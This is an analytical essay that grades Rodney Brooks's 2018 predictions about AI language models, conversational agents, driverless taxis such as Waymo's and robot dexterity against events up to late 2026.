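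The Turing test judges a machine by whether its written conversation can pass for a person's, and Asimov's three laws are rules for robots from science fiction. Brooks wanted the press and researchers to stop treating either as a measure of progress, and wrote beside the prediction, "I wish, I really wish." He had dated the change no earlier than (NET) 2022, so the prediction was already correct on 1 January 2022, when he noted that both still turned up in the popular press. He also graded whether the change itself had happened, though the format did not require it. He expected it to come in 2022 and wondered in brackets whether he was "guilty of confirmation bias". In January 2023 he observed that the Turing test had been missing from the excited coverage of ChatGPT. In January 2024 he cited an article in *Nature* on its absence and declared the matter settled, though neither update mentions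 Asimov.

Brooks had predicted, and hoped, that people would "mature" beyond the test. In 2023 he also gave a different explanation for the change, writing that the performance of ChatGPT and similar systems "pushes way past the old comparisons". This suggests that the test lost its standing partly because machines had become so good at conversation.

### Are language models "beyond deep learning"?

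Brooks also said that somebody was already working on the "next big thing" and had published papers about it, and that many claims to have found it would appear before 2023, but "none of them will pan out". In January 2024 he claimed victory, writing that large language models had clearly become the next big thing by March 2023 and that the key idea had appeared in 2017 in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". That paper introduced the transformer, the network design on which these models are built. Brooks admitted to some luck with both the predicted time window and the paper.

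A large language model is itself a deep neural network, which Brooks doesn't dispute. In January 2026 he described how deep learning grew out of simple artificial neurons and a training method called backpropagation, and wrote that language models are "built on top of these sorts of networks with many more layers". If "beyond deep learning" means a different technique, the prediction has not come true and remains open until the end of 2027.

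Brooks's best defence is in a comment exchange under his 2018 post. A reader agreed with nearly everything in the post but wanted to replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning", which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The reader argued that deep learning is the general idea of assembling adjustable blocks and tuning them by gradient-based methods, and compared it to the heat engine, an idea that survived the decline of steam engines. Brooks began his reply "Thanks Yann". The argument would suit Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, but a first name is not enough to establish that he wrote it.

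Brooks answered that he had expected the hype around deep learning to burst, not deep learning itself to go away. He expected a new "poster child" for the power of AI to attract a new bubble within a few years. On this reading the prediction was about fashion, and language models fit it well. As a test, Brooks predicted that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new poster child more often than deep learning. He did not report any such count when he graded the prediction, though somebody with access to the applications could still make one.

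His prediction would have been easier to defend if he had accepted Yann's amendment. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label, so they are much more plausibly "beyond supervised learning" than beyond deep learning.

The main evidence against the grade is what Brooks himself wrote in January 2022. He listed transformers, foundation models (large trained models that developers adapt to particular uses) and unsupervised learning as candidates, but complained that they all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he said, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". Transformers were what the field produced, but two years later he gave himself a good grade without mentioning the earlier remark or explaining why he had changed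 his mind.

Brooks also did not recognise language models as the next big thing when they arrived. In his January 2023 review, a month after ChatGPT had become famous, he named neurosymbolic AI as the most likely candidate, though he said in a bracketed aside that he doubted it would last. He suggested that ChatGPT might itself count as neurosymbolic, because it contained more mechanism than a plain network. But in some new, undated predictions at the end of the review, he wrote that language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. He later said that they had become the next big thing by March 2023.

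The grade also conflicts with his claim about false contenders. Enthusiasts had been making large claims about language models since at least 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. In January 2021 Brooks endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board, said there was "really nothing there", and predicted that its random output would keep it out of any serious product. One reader objected that Brooks had ignored how transformers improve as they grow, and that GPT-3 could do arithmetic and solve common-sense puzzles without being specifically trained to. Brooks can so far claim a correct prediction only if language models are the next big thing, but in that case this reader and others like him had backed the right contender before 2023, and Brooks's claim that "none of them will pan out" was wrong.

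The rest of the prediction deserves little credit. Asked in 2019 for references to the papers he had in mind, Brooks laughed off the request because researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year and nobody could know which line of work would succeed. With that many papers, some forerunner of any later success almost certainly existed. The start date could have proved wrong, and Brooks only narrowly avoided that. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A grader who dates the next big thing from that day would have to colour NET 2023 red for a one-month error, which a score based on distance would barely penalise.

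Brooks was right that the AI field would find something new to be excited about at about the time he predicted. He has not shown that it goes beyond deep learning, so a fair grader would leave that part of his prediction open.

### The conversational agent

Brooks predicted an agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns. He expected deployment to follow quickly after a laboratory demonstration, because millions of people already had suitable devices at home, such as the Amazon Echo. In January 2023 he saw no sign of such an agent. Nobody seemed to have connected ChatGPT to speech, and it did not keep track of an individual over time. A year later he marked half of the prediction as met. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he thought it avoided the repeated patterns, but it had "no updatable memory" beyond the text of the current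 conversation. He added that long-term context might take a long time to arrive.

Memory across conversations arrived within weeks, at least as a product feature. In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory for ChatGPT that stores notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations, and in April it opened the feature to most paying users. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT also refer to a user's past chats. Google and Anthropic had added similar features to their assistants by the end of 2025. Brooks still graded his prediction too optimistic in January 2026.

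The 2018 wording requires only that the agent carry long-term context, and doesn't specify where the agent should store it. Brooks complained in January 2024 that ChatGPT had no memory it could update, and a list of notes that the system adds to and revises is such a memory. There is still an argument for that grade, because these systems keep their notes outside the neural network and feed them back to it as text, so the network learns nothing from repeated conversations with the same person. An assistant can also miss something that any acquaintance would remember.

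The missing label on "2025" makes the grade more uncertain still, because the same facts can earn opposite colours.

| Reading of "deployed 2025" | If the memory features count | If they don't count |
|---|---|---|
| NET 2025 | Too pessimistic: OpenAI deployed memory in 2024 | Right |
| BY 2025 | Right | Too optimistic |

Brooks's grade makes sense only in the bottom right-hand cell, so he must have read the date as a deadline and decided that the assistants of 2025 did not meet it. That reading of the date is reasonable, since he wrote NET beside the laboratory demonstration but not beside the deployment. With the date as a deadline, most outside graders would probably give him a hit, so he seems to have marked himself down. But his stricter view of memory fits his general position that language models lack something essential, so he gave up less by grading himself low than it first appears.

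The same question will return before 2030, the earliest date Brooks gave for an AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse. In the table, he explained this only by adding that no day should be "the repeat of another day", as every day was for the AI systems of 2018. An assistant that remembers yesterday's conversation already meets a loose version of that condition. Unless Brooks explains what he meant before somebody claims to have built such a system, he will have to define the event while grading his prediction of it.

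## Robotaxis against the 2018 predictions, 2019 to 2026

Brooks expected driverless taxis to spread in stages. The first services would use marked stops, like buses, and run only in certain weather and at certain hours. They would reach fifty cities before any of them could pick people up and drop them off anywhere, as Uber and Lyft drivers do. Waymo instead did without marked stops, and by 2024 its San Francisco service was very close to Brooks's later stage, eight years before the earliest date he had given for it.

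| 2018 prediction | Date | Nearest event by November 2026 | Outcome on the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Waymo opens to the public in Chandler, Arizona (2020) | Right, unless Chandler is a major city |
| Services in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo reaches ten cities (March 2026) | Right |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo serves 13 to 15 areas (November 2026) | Not yet due |
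| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off | NET 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco (2024) | Disputed |
| Services on all streets in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | NET 2035 | None | Not yet due |

### Chandler and the date of the first service

When Brooks published his list, Waymo had been running cars with nobody inside them on public roads around Phoenix for only a few weeks. In 2019 it began carrying passengers without a driver in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and in October 2020 it opened the service to the public. Brooks refused to count the service. In January 2021 he cited a news story in which Waymo acknowledged that the cars still had "remote overseers", and he complained that the company would not say whether one overseer handled more than one car. He also listed questions for reporters to ask about any supposedly driverless car,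 including whether an employee inside could stop it, whether a second car followed to prevent collisions, and whether anyone elsewhere could intervene, even just by setting a point for the car to drive to.

A year later he graded the prediction correct, in a review that gave its date as NET 2021 instead of NET 2022. The change looks like a copying error and makes no difference to the grade. The Chandler service opened in 2020, before both dates, so if it counts, the prediction failed under either. If it doesn't count, the choice of date matters only if another service began during 2021. The nearest candidate was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which made its first driverless pick-up in San Francisco late that year. By Brooks's account, the passenger was a Cruise employee and two colleagues talked to him through the car, so this was not a taxi service.

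Chandler is a closer case. Brooks mostly objected to the remote overseers and the tiny number of rides, which made the service a "giant cash drain". He mentioned neither point in the row he wrote in 2018, although he had written above the table that he was predicting sustainable businesses. His better argument, which an outside grader should accept, is that the row requires a major American city and Chandler is a suburb.

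### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in San Francisco. In 2022 it had about 32 cars, which ran from around 10:30 pm to 5 am on nights with good weather. This was close to the restricted service Brooks had predicted for 2022 or later, so he did well on timing.

Brooks took three Cruise rides in one evening that year. In January 2023 he reported that they took about twice as long as rides with a human driver. The cars made three right turns to avoid unprotected left turns, and one stopped beside construction work, so he had to walk into a traffic lane to get in. He congratulated Cruise on getting so far, but noted that it was losing $5 million a day and called the service "decades away from profitability".

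Brooks also called it "a truly driverless taxi service". By January 2024 he had changed his mind, because Cruise had admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. He wrote in capitals that this was not driverless, and that readers should assume the same about Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise. He had been asking since 2021 about the people behind such services, so he was applying an existing objection to new information about his three rides. But the episode also suggests that passengers who find the driver's seat empty will naturally call the taxi driverless, as Brooks did.

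Cruise's service ended after an accident in 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit them and then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull over. GM suspended operations late that year and closed the programme in December 2024, after spending nearly a decade and $10 billion on it.

In January 2024, Hiltzik wrote that skeptics may have felt "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo later told customers, including Brooks, by email that it had given 4 million rides in 2024. Brooks remarked that this was about 4 million more than any other company in the United States.

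### Waymo's growth

Waymo's published ride figures grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, then stopped moving.

| Date | Rides a week | Cities or areas |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | 13 or 15 |

The first and fourth ride figures come from Oh (2026), *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The February figure comes from Waymo's announcement of a $16 billion investment round (2026). The 2025 figure comes from the forecasting service FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* (2026), which also quotes Waymo's November 2026 statement. El Comercio's *California prohíbe los robotaxis de Waymo en sus autopistas* (2026) gives the same November figure and describes it as rides on local streets.

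In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo reported more than 14 million trips that year and said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch considers that highly improbable and expects the next published weekly figure to be around 650,000, but notes that the service kept growing while the published figure did not change. Recall filings covered 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November, and weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. Some of those miles are tests or empty trips between passengers, so rides may not have risen as fast.

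Brooks's ten-city prediction was clearly correct. At the end of 2024 Waymo served San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and then Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. It reached ten cities more than a year after the earliest date Brooks had given.

A strict grader could argue that the event still hasn't happened, because Brooks had specified that the cars would be "used with drivers at other times". In 2018 he explained that operators might have to hire people to drive whenever the cars couldn't drive themselves. In January 2025 he discussed the prediction as though it concerned private owners sending their Teslas out to earn fares, an idea he now thought unlikely before 2050. He said Tesla's hype had "suckered" him. Waymo's service matches neither reading, and the prediction is right under both.

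Waymo is still far short of fifty cities, though it has grown faster than Brooks expected. In January 2026 he thought it had a good shot at reaching ten by the end of the year, and it would then have to quintuple in 2027 to beat his prediction. Waymo reached ten by March. In July, when Brooks scored the fifty-city prediction early, he still described ten as the company's goal for 2026. By late October FutureSearch counted 15 cities. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also gives 15, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas. Waymo would need to more than triple from 15 in a year to reach fifty.

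Those totals also count metropolitan areas, while Brooks predicted a number of cities. San Francisco and San Jose are separate cities on the list of the hundred biggest in the US, but Waymo treats the Bay Area as one market. A grader counting city by city would get a higher total, though probably still well below fifty. Service also varies by city. Waymo opened its app to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026, but in Las Vegas it still covered only 24 square miles and was adding riders gradually.

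### Zoox and Tesla

Brooks wrote in January 2026 that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered to the future of self-driving cars in the United States. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, was then giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported in the spring that Zoox would enlarge both areas and start testing in Austin and Miami. In July Brooks still thought Zoox was "not really available to the public".

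Brooks's easiest wins have come from Tesla. In April 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat any that were on the road at the end of that year, and there were none. When Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025, it had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the fleet there would reach 500 by the end of the year, and a month later he said it would double. By the spring of 2026 Tesla still ran the service only in Austin, according to InsideEVs, and only a limited number of its cars had no human monitor on board.

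Brooks may have been too dismissive of Tesla when he wrote in January 2026 that the company was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without driver controls. By November Tesla had launched its Cybercab in Austin. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that federal safety regulators opened an investigation one day after the launch. A launch under investigation may not be the realistic deployment Brooks had in mind.

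### Construction zones, police and the freeway ban

The worst setback to Waymo's service came on 11 November 2026, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) describes the two incidents that led to the order. Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

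It was Waymo's second freeway suspension of the year. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company opened California freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025, withdrew in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, and returned in July. Waymo had other problems too. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses displaying their stop signs, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets. In late November 2026 it filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, and storms stopped the Bay Area service for two days.

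These failures fit an early warning from Brooks. In his 2018 post, he recalled writing a year earlier about temporary signs that drivers must read and the difficulty police would have dealing with driverless cars. In 2026, both problems were serious enough to keep the largest operator off the freeways.

But they don't change the result for any of his dates. None of the taxi rows requires freeways, and he allowed the NET 2032 service to cover "a restricted geographical area". Waymo kept running its taxis on ordinary streets, including more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles. Its injury record is also much better than its recalls might suggest. Waymo calculates that across 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is the company's own analysis, though the Los Angeles Times also describes the cars as relatively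 safe and found that their crash rate per mile was falling.

### Hemming and hawing over NET 2032

In January 2025, Brooks (2025) acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one in his prediction, eight years before the date he had given. Under his own colour code, the date should have turned red. Instead he put Waymo's service under a new label, "hemming and hawing", saying that people help the cars and that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

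When a car can't resolve a situation, it sends a request to an operations centre, where a helper looks at its camera images and gives it an instruction, such as to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck. The car then steers itself through the manoeuvre. Brooks distinguished these helpers from the customer agents whom passengers can call and the gig workers who go out to a stranded car to do things like shut a door.

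Waymo disclosed a little about how its cars get help from staff after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when the cars blocked intersections with dark traffic lights. The company explained that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but may sometimes request confirmation from a person, so the cars sometimes needed help even in a situation they had a rule for. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

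How often people intervene is much less clear. In January 2025 Brooks cited unnamed reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he put it at every few miles. In a Hacker News discussion of his scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an anonymous commenter had heard from friends that the figure was more than 100 miles. Neither source is good evidence, and the difference matters because Brooks cares about remote help mainly because it costs money.

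A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that each request takes a helper one minute and that the fleet covers 6 million miles a week. At one request every mile or two, helpers would answer 3 to 6 million requests, which is full-time work for 1,250 to 2,500 people. At one request every 100 miles, 25 people could do it. A taxi on the road day and night needs more than four full-time drivers, so 4,488 human-driven ones would need nearly 19,000. Even on Brooks's figures, then, the cars would save most of the drivers' labour. (The calculation leaves out the people who clean, charge and rescue the cars, and few taxis really run all day and night.)

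Brooks also cites the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 4, a car drives itself within a set area and under set conditions, and no human needs to take over. Level 5 removes those limits. He argues that a car that calls for help is "somewhat less" than level 4.

Waymo's service, as Brooks describes it, does fit the standard's own definition of level 4. The 2021 revision separates remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice so that the trip can continue. A level 4 car may receive remote assistance as long as its own system does the driving and can bring the car to a safe stop without help. The blackout is a reason to doubt how well the cars choose where to stop, but nobody had to take over the driving.

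### What Brooks had written beforehand

The Hacker News commenter who doubted the intervention figure also complained that Brooks's standard was so "broad and ambiguous" that Waymo could probably never meet it. He thought Brooks would find another objection even if Waymo announced one intervention per thousand miles.

Brooks can answer that he set his standard long before Waymo came close to meeting it. In a comment dated 1 January 2019, about five years before the San Francisco service, he wrote that truly driverless means "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely". He therefore didn't invent the objection to save the prediction. The comment's wording is narrower than his later position, however, since a helper who suggests a lane isn't obviously "operating" the car. He first extended the standard to advice in his January 2021 questions for reporters, where he asked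 about people who could only set a waypoint. By January 2022 he was writing that "self-driving" had always meant having nobody "in the loop at a company office".

All of this came after the prediction, and Brooks wrote the 2019 comment beside a different row, the one for the first restricted service. Beside the NET 2032 row he had written only "This is what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do today," which compares what passengers get. The rest of the 2018 post doesn't mention remote helpers either. When he described Waymo's first tests around Phoenix, he was struck that the cars were unoccupied, and he repeated a joke about "driverless driverless cars", as distinct from earlier ones with an engineer or two in the front seats.

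His complaint about stopping places has better support in the original wording, because the row requires "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off. Waymo sometimes left him half a block from his house, even in the rain, and gave him no way to change the spot, whereas a human driver would have stopped at his door. Still, "arbitrary" contrasted with the marked stops he had expected in the early services, and most readers would apply the word to a service that lets passengers choose any destination in its area and get out close to it.

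Brooks could also have used the profitability test from his 2018 post. Under that test, Waymo may not have reached this milestone yet. He put its annualised revenue at around 350 million dollars in January 2026, and a year earlier he had guessed that it had spent more than 10 billion. Waymo then raised another 16 billion from investors and hadn't shown that it could support itself. The prediction would therefore remain open, and would fail only if Waymo became profitable before 2032.

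But it would be odd to require a robotaxi to earn more than the services it has to match. He named ride-share services as the standard for this row, and he noted in 2021 that the companies were "still losing money". He didn't mention profit in his comments on the row.

Brooks weakened his own case in July 2026, when he relaxed the fifty-city prediction to allow remote operators because the world had "changed out from under" him. If he had extended that concession to the NET 2032 row, he would have had to colour the row red. He left the row in the table and explained that, where the industry hadn't delivered what it promised, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions." He may in fact regard the matter as closed. He counted six self-driving dates from 2031 to 2045 as still open, but the table has seven, and the total works if NET 2032 is no longer one of them. (He could also have miscounted.)

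The prediction failed on its 2018 wording. By 2024 people in San Francisco could use an app to call a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat and ride it to an address of their choice, which is what the row and the comment beside it describe. Brooks is right that remote helpers make the technology less impressive and the business harder, but he could have said so and still given himself the red mark. He deserves credit for telling readers about the helpers when the companies did not.

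### The chart of promises and a fairer baseline

Brooks's favourite evidence that he did well is his slide of the car industry's promises, which he took from a website in March 2017. For example, Audi expected full autonomy by 2017 and Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. Each January he shades the dates that have passed without success. He counted 12 of 21 predictions as lapsed in January 2021, 17 of 23 in January 2022, and 18 of 20 in January 2026. He doesn't explain why the totals vary. He has always found that none of the predictions has come true, even late.

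Brooks counts none of the promises as kept, so the exact total hardly matters. His strict definition of autonomy, which he also applies to Waymo, matters more. Under a looser definition, most of the promises would probably still fail, because carmakers were promising their own products and Waymo's taxis don't fulfil a promise made by Audi. The slide is good evidence that the car industry was wildly overconfident in 2017, but weak evidence of Brooks's skill as a forecaster.

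Expert surveys would make a more neutral baseline, but none from the time obviously matches Brooks's questions. The nearest is a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which machine-learning researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform human truck drivers by 2027. Trucking differs from running a taxi service, and the researchers were not transport specialists. Still, people who expected such progress in trucking would probably have agreed with Brooks that driverless taxis would not reach ten cities before 2025. They would have been less likely to agree that no city would have a good service before 2032.

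If that is roughly what informed outsiders believed, Brooks's early dates were sensible but not very distinctive, and he was wrong about the date that differed most from their views. He also got the order wrong. He had dated service with marked stops in fifty cities four years earlier than service with free choice of stops in one city, but Waymo offered flexible pick-up in one city first and then extended it to others. Brooks had expected cities to adapt to driverless cars with special lanes, reserved zones and new pick-up rules. In January 2022 he conceded that he had perhaps been "projecting my solution" onto companies that were replacing human-driven cars one for one.

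## Robot hands, home robots and humanoids, 2018 to 2026

Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and his group at MIT started building humanoid robots in 1992. Five predictions on his 2018 list are about what robots will be able to do, with dates from 2025 to 2048.

| 2018 prediction | Date | Brooks's latest verdict | Outcome on the 2018 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
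| Dexterous hands are generally available | NET 2030 BY 2040 | Very slow progress (January 2026) | Not yet due |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo (July 2026) | Lab date right, unless four-legged robots count; products not yet due |
| A robot gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early (July 2026) | Not yet due |
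| A robot takes a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demo (January 2026); deployment called early (July 2026) | Lab date right; deployment not yet due |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | None yet | Not yet due |

The dates for both laboratory demonstrations have passed, so only a demonstration from before those dates could still prove Brooks wrong.

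Brooks doesn't always treat his "no earlier than" (NET) dates as lower limits. In July 2026 he wrote that his two dates for home robot products, 2030 and 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had yet shown such a robot in a laboratory. Slow progress can't make a NET date wrong, so he seems to have been thinking of them as the years he hoped the products would arrive, much as he had written about the Mars colony.

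In 2018 a reader named Tony objected to the prediction about dogs, arguing that Brooks had put skilled robot hands and a dog-like robot in the wrong order. He said that dogs' intelligence evolved many millions of years before skilled hands and needs much less brain. He also noted that the robot only has to "seem" as intelligent as a dog, which would let developers take short cuts, and he expected robots to give people a pet-like social experience within five years. Brooks replied that he had given "no earlier than" dates for both predictions and so had not really specified an order. He added that dogs are very dexterous with their paws and mouths. But the prediction mentions only intelligence, attentiveness and faithfulness, so a robot that could hardly pick up a ball might satisfy it.

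### The argument against learning from video

In 2018, alongside his prediction about hands, Brooks noted that the hands on widely deployed robots had not improved in forty years. Most are still either suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. In January 2026 he acknowledged that suction grippers had become much better at picking goods out of jumbled piles, but he had seen very little progress in hands with jointed fingers, which nobody had made strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

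Humanoid makers hope to give their robots dexterity through machine learning. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks explains why he expects them to fail. The companies say that one human-shaped robot could do millions of jobs without anyone having to rearrange the work. To do that, the robot must handle objects about as well as a person does. If it can't, the customer may as well buy a cheaper machine designed for the job.

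Companies teach these robots mainly through teleoperation or video of people. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, plans to train them on first-person video of everyday tasks. Tesla has workers fold T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras.

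Brooks objects that video records where the fingers go but leaves out how hard they press and what they feel. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles with the matches and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons have sensors for stretch and force.

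Machines have learned other skills from recordings, so Brooks has to explain why hands should be different. His answer is that engineers had prepared the data carefully in each of the three great successes of machine learning:

- Speech recognition doesn't start from the raw signal of a microphone. Software cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs.
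- Image recognition uses networks that look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so a cat in the corner counts as the same thing as a cat in the middle. The design imitates cells that biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys.
- Language models break text into roughly 50,000 words and word fragments, and GPT-3 turned each of them into a list of 12,288 numbers before doing anything else.

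People spent a long time working out how to record sound, pictures and language and reproduce them elsewhere later. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch, so Brooks concludes that companies are collecting the wrong data.

Brooks also thinks robot developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They usually train a policy, which takes the current sensor readings and outputs the robot's next movement. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan with several stages and use touch to adjust their actions within it. Someone lighting a match, for example, might feel the same pressure when pulling it from the box and when holding it against the striking strip, but should respond differently. In January 2026 he said he was confident both criticisms would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a third argument, that learning might be the wrong approach altogether.

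The comparison with speech, images and language gives a plausible reason for doubt, but it can't prove that touch data is necessary. It is weakest for language, because by Brooks's own account software learns the word fragments and their numbers largely from the text itself. One reader pointed out that skeptics had long believed a machine couldn't master language without experiencing the things words refer to. Language models became fluent anyway, he argued, so robots might become dexterous from enough video. He also gave the best answer to this objection, that the internet already held a vast amount of text but holds no comparable record of skilled movement.

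Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He said nobody without touch could reach into the inside pocket of a bag, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one. This example supports him better than the match does, because the woman in the films had relied on her fingertips all her life. Her difficulty shows how people light matches, but it doesn't show whether a machine could learn to do it differently.

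### What robots have learned without touch

Brooks's essay cited fifteen challenge tasks from Benjie Holson, a close colleague at Robust.AI, to illustrate what robot hands could not do. Holson had proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of household jobs that an eight-year-old can manage, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events. He demonstrated the tasks himself. He doubted that most robot hands could even make the sliding fingertip movement that opens a dog-waste bag.

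Three months later the robotics company Physical Intelligence had done most of Holson's tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company took a large model already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on each of Holson's, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. Its robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, turned a key in a lock, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich and used the dog-waste bag. The company claimed the gold-medal task in three events and the silver in the other two. Its robot could not hang up the inside-out shirt because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and the company didn't count the peeled orange because the robot had used a tool.

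The robots had simple pincers and no force sensors. Holson, quoted in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, explains that a camera on the robot's wrist captures the rubber on the fingers bending, or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from that. He had chosen the sandwich task because he thought spreading needs force feedback, and the key task because he thought it needs a hand with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

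These results are the best reply to Brooks's essay. They show that camera images carry more information about force than he acknowledged, and that some tasks he and his colleague considered infeasible don't require touch sensors. They don't help when the camera can't see the object, as with the keys in the pocket. Holson said that nobody knows yet how robots will solve that problem.

The results also leave Brooks's criticism of Tesla and Figure partly intact, because Physical Intelligence trained its robots on these tasks through teleoperation. The company agrees with Brooks that robots can't learn physical skills from the web alone. When it trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier training on robots, the model completed none of them and got 9 per cent of the way through on average. Brooks and Physical Intelligence disagree about whether the physical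 data must include touch. Physical Intelligence has also published work on how its models become able to learn from human video as they get larger, which would count against Brooks more directly if it holds up for difficult tasks. In March 2026 it gave its models a memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Brooks's description of a policy no longer fits these models well, because they can use information about what they have already done.

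But the robots were unreliable. On average they succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task, although the company said it hadn't done everything it could to raise those figures. Holson warned that they might fail if the table, the lighting or the sock were different. He said each step towards more general ability seems to need about ten times as much data.

Holson nevertheless shortened his forecast. He used to think home robots were at least fifteen years away, but by 2026 he thought they were at least six years away. That means 2032 or later, which is still compatible with Brooks's NET 2030 for an expensive home robot. In his scorecard, published ten days after the Physical Intelligence results, Brooks wrote that learning methods had "failed to accelerate performance" for jointed hands. Results from robots with pincers can't refute that claim, but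 they weaken his argument for it, because he had given the lack of touch data as a main reason why learning would fail.

### Why a bigger robot is more dangerous

Brooks thinks walking is a separate obstacle. People save effort by storing energy in their tendons, and their springy legs do much of the balancing. Today's humanoids are stiff. When one starts to tip, its motors quickly put a lot of energy into its legs to place a foot correctly. If that works, the robot sheds the extra energy within a few hundred milliseconds by pushing against the ground. If it falls anyway, its fast-moving metal legs may hit somebody.

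The danger grows steeply with size. If a designer multiplies every length of a robot by s, its volume and mass grow by s³. A robot 50 per cent bigger weighs 1.5³ = 3.375 times as much, and one twice as big weighs 8 times as much. Brooks argues that the motors must put in energy in the same proportion. The energy of the fall itself grows even faster, because a taller robot also falls further:

Energy = mass × gravity × height, which grows as s³ × s = s⁴

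By this measure a robot of double the size hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Brooks adds that the strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s², so the bigger robot needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid when it walks. (In January 2026 he misremembered his own argument and wrote that the danger grows with the cube of the robot's weight. It grows with the cube of the robot's height, or roughly in proportion to its weight.)

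Makers can reduce the danger by building small, light robots, and many have begun to. But a light robot can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main reasons people give for wanting humanoids. Makers also can't rely on the red stop button that other industrial robots have, because cutting power to a balancing robot may make it fall over.

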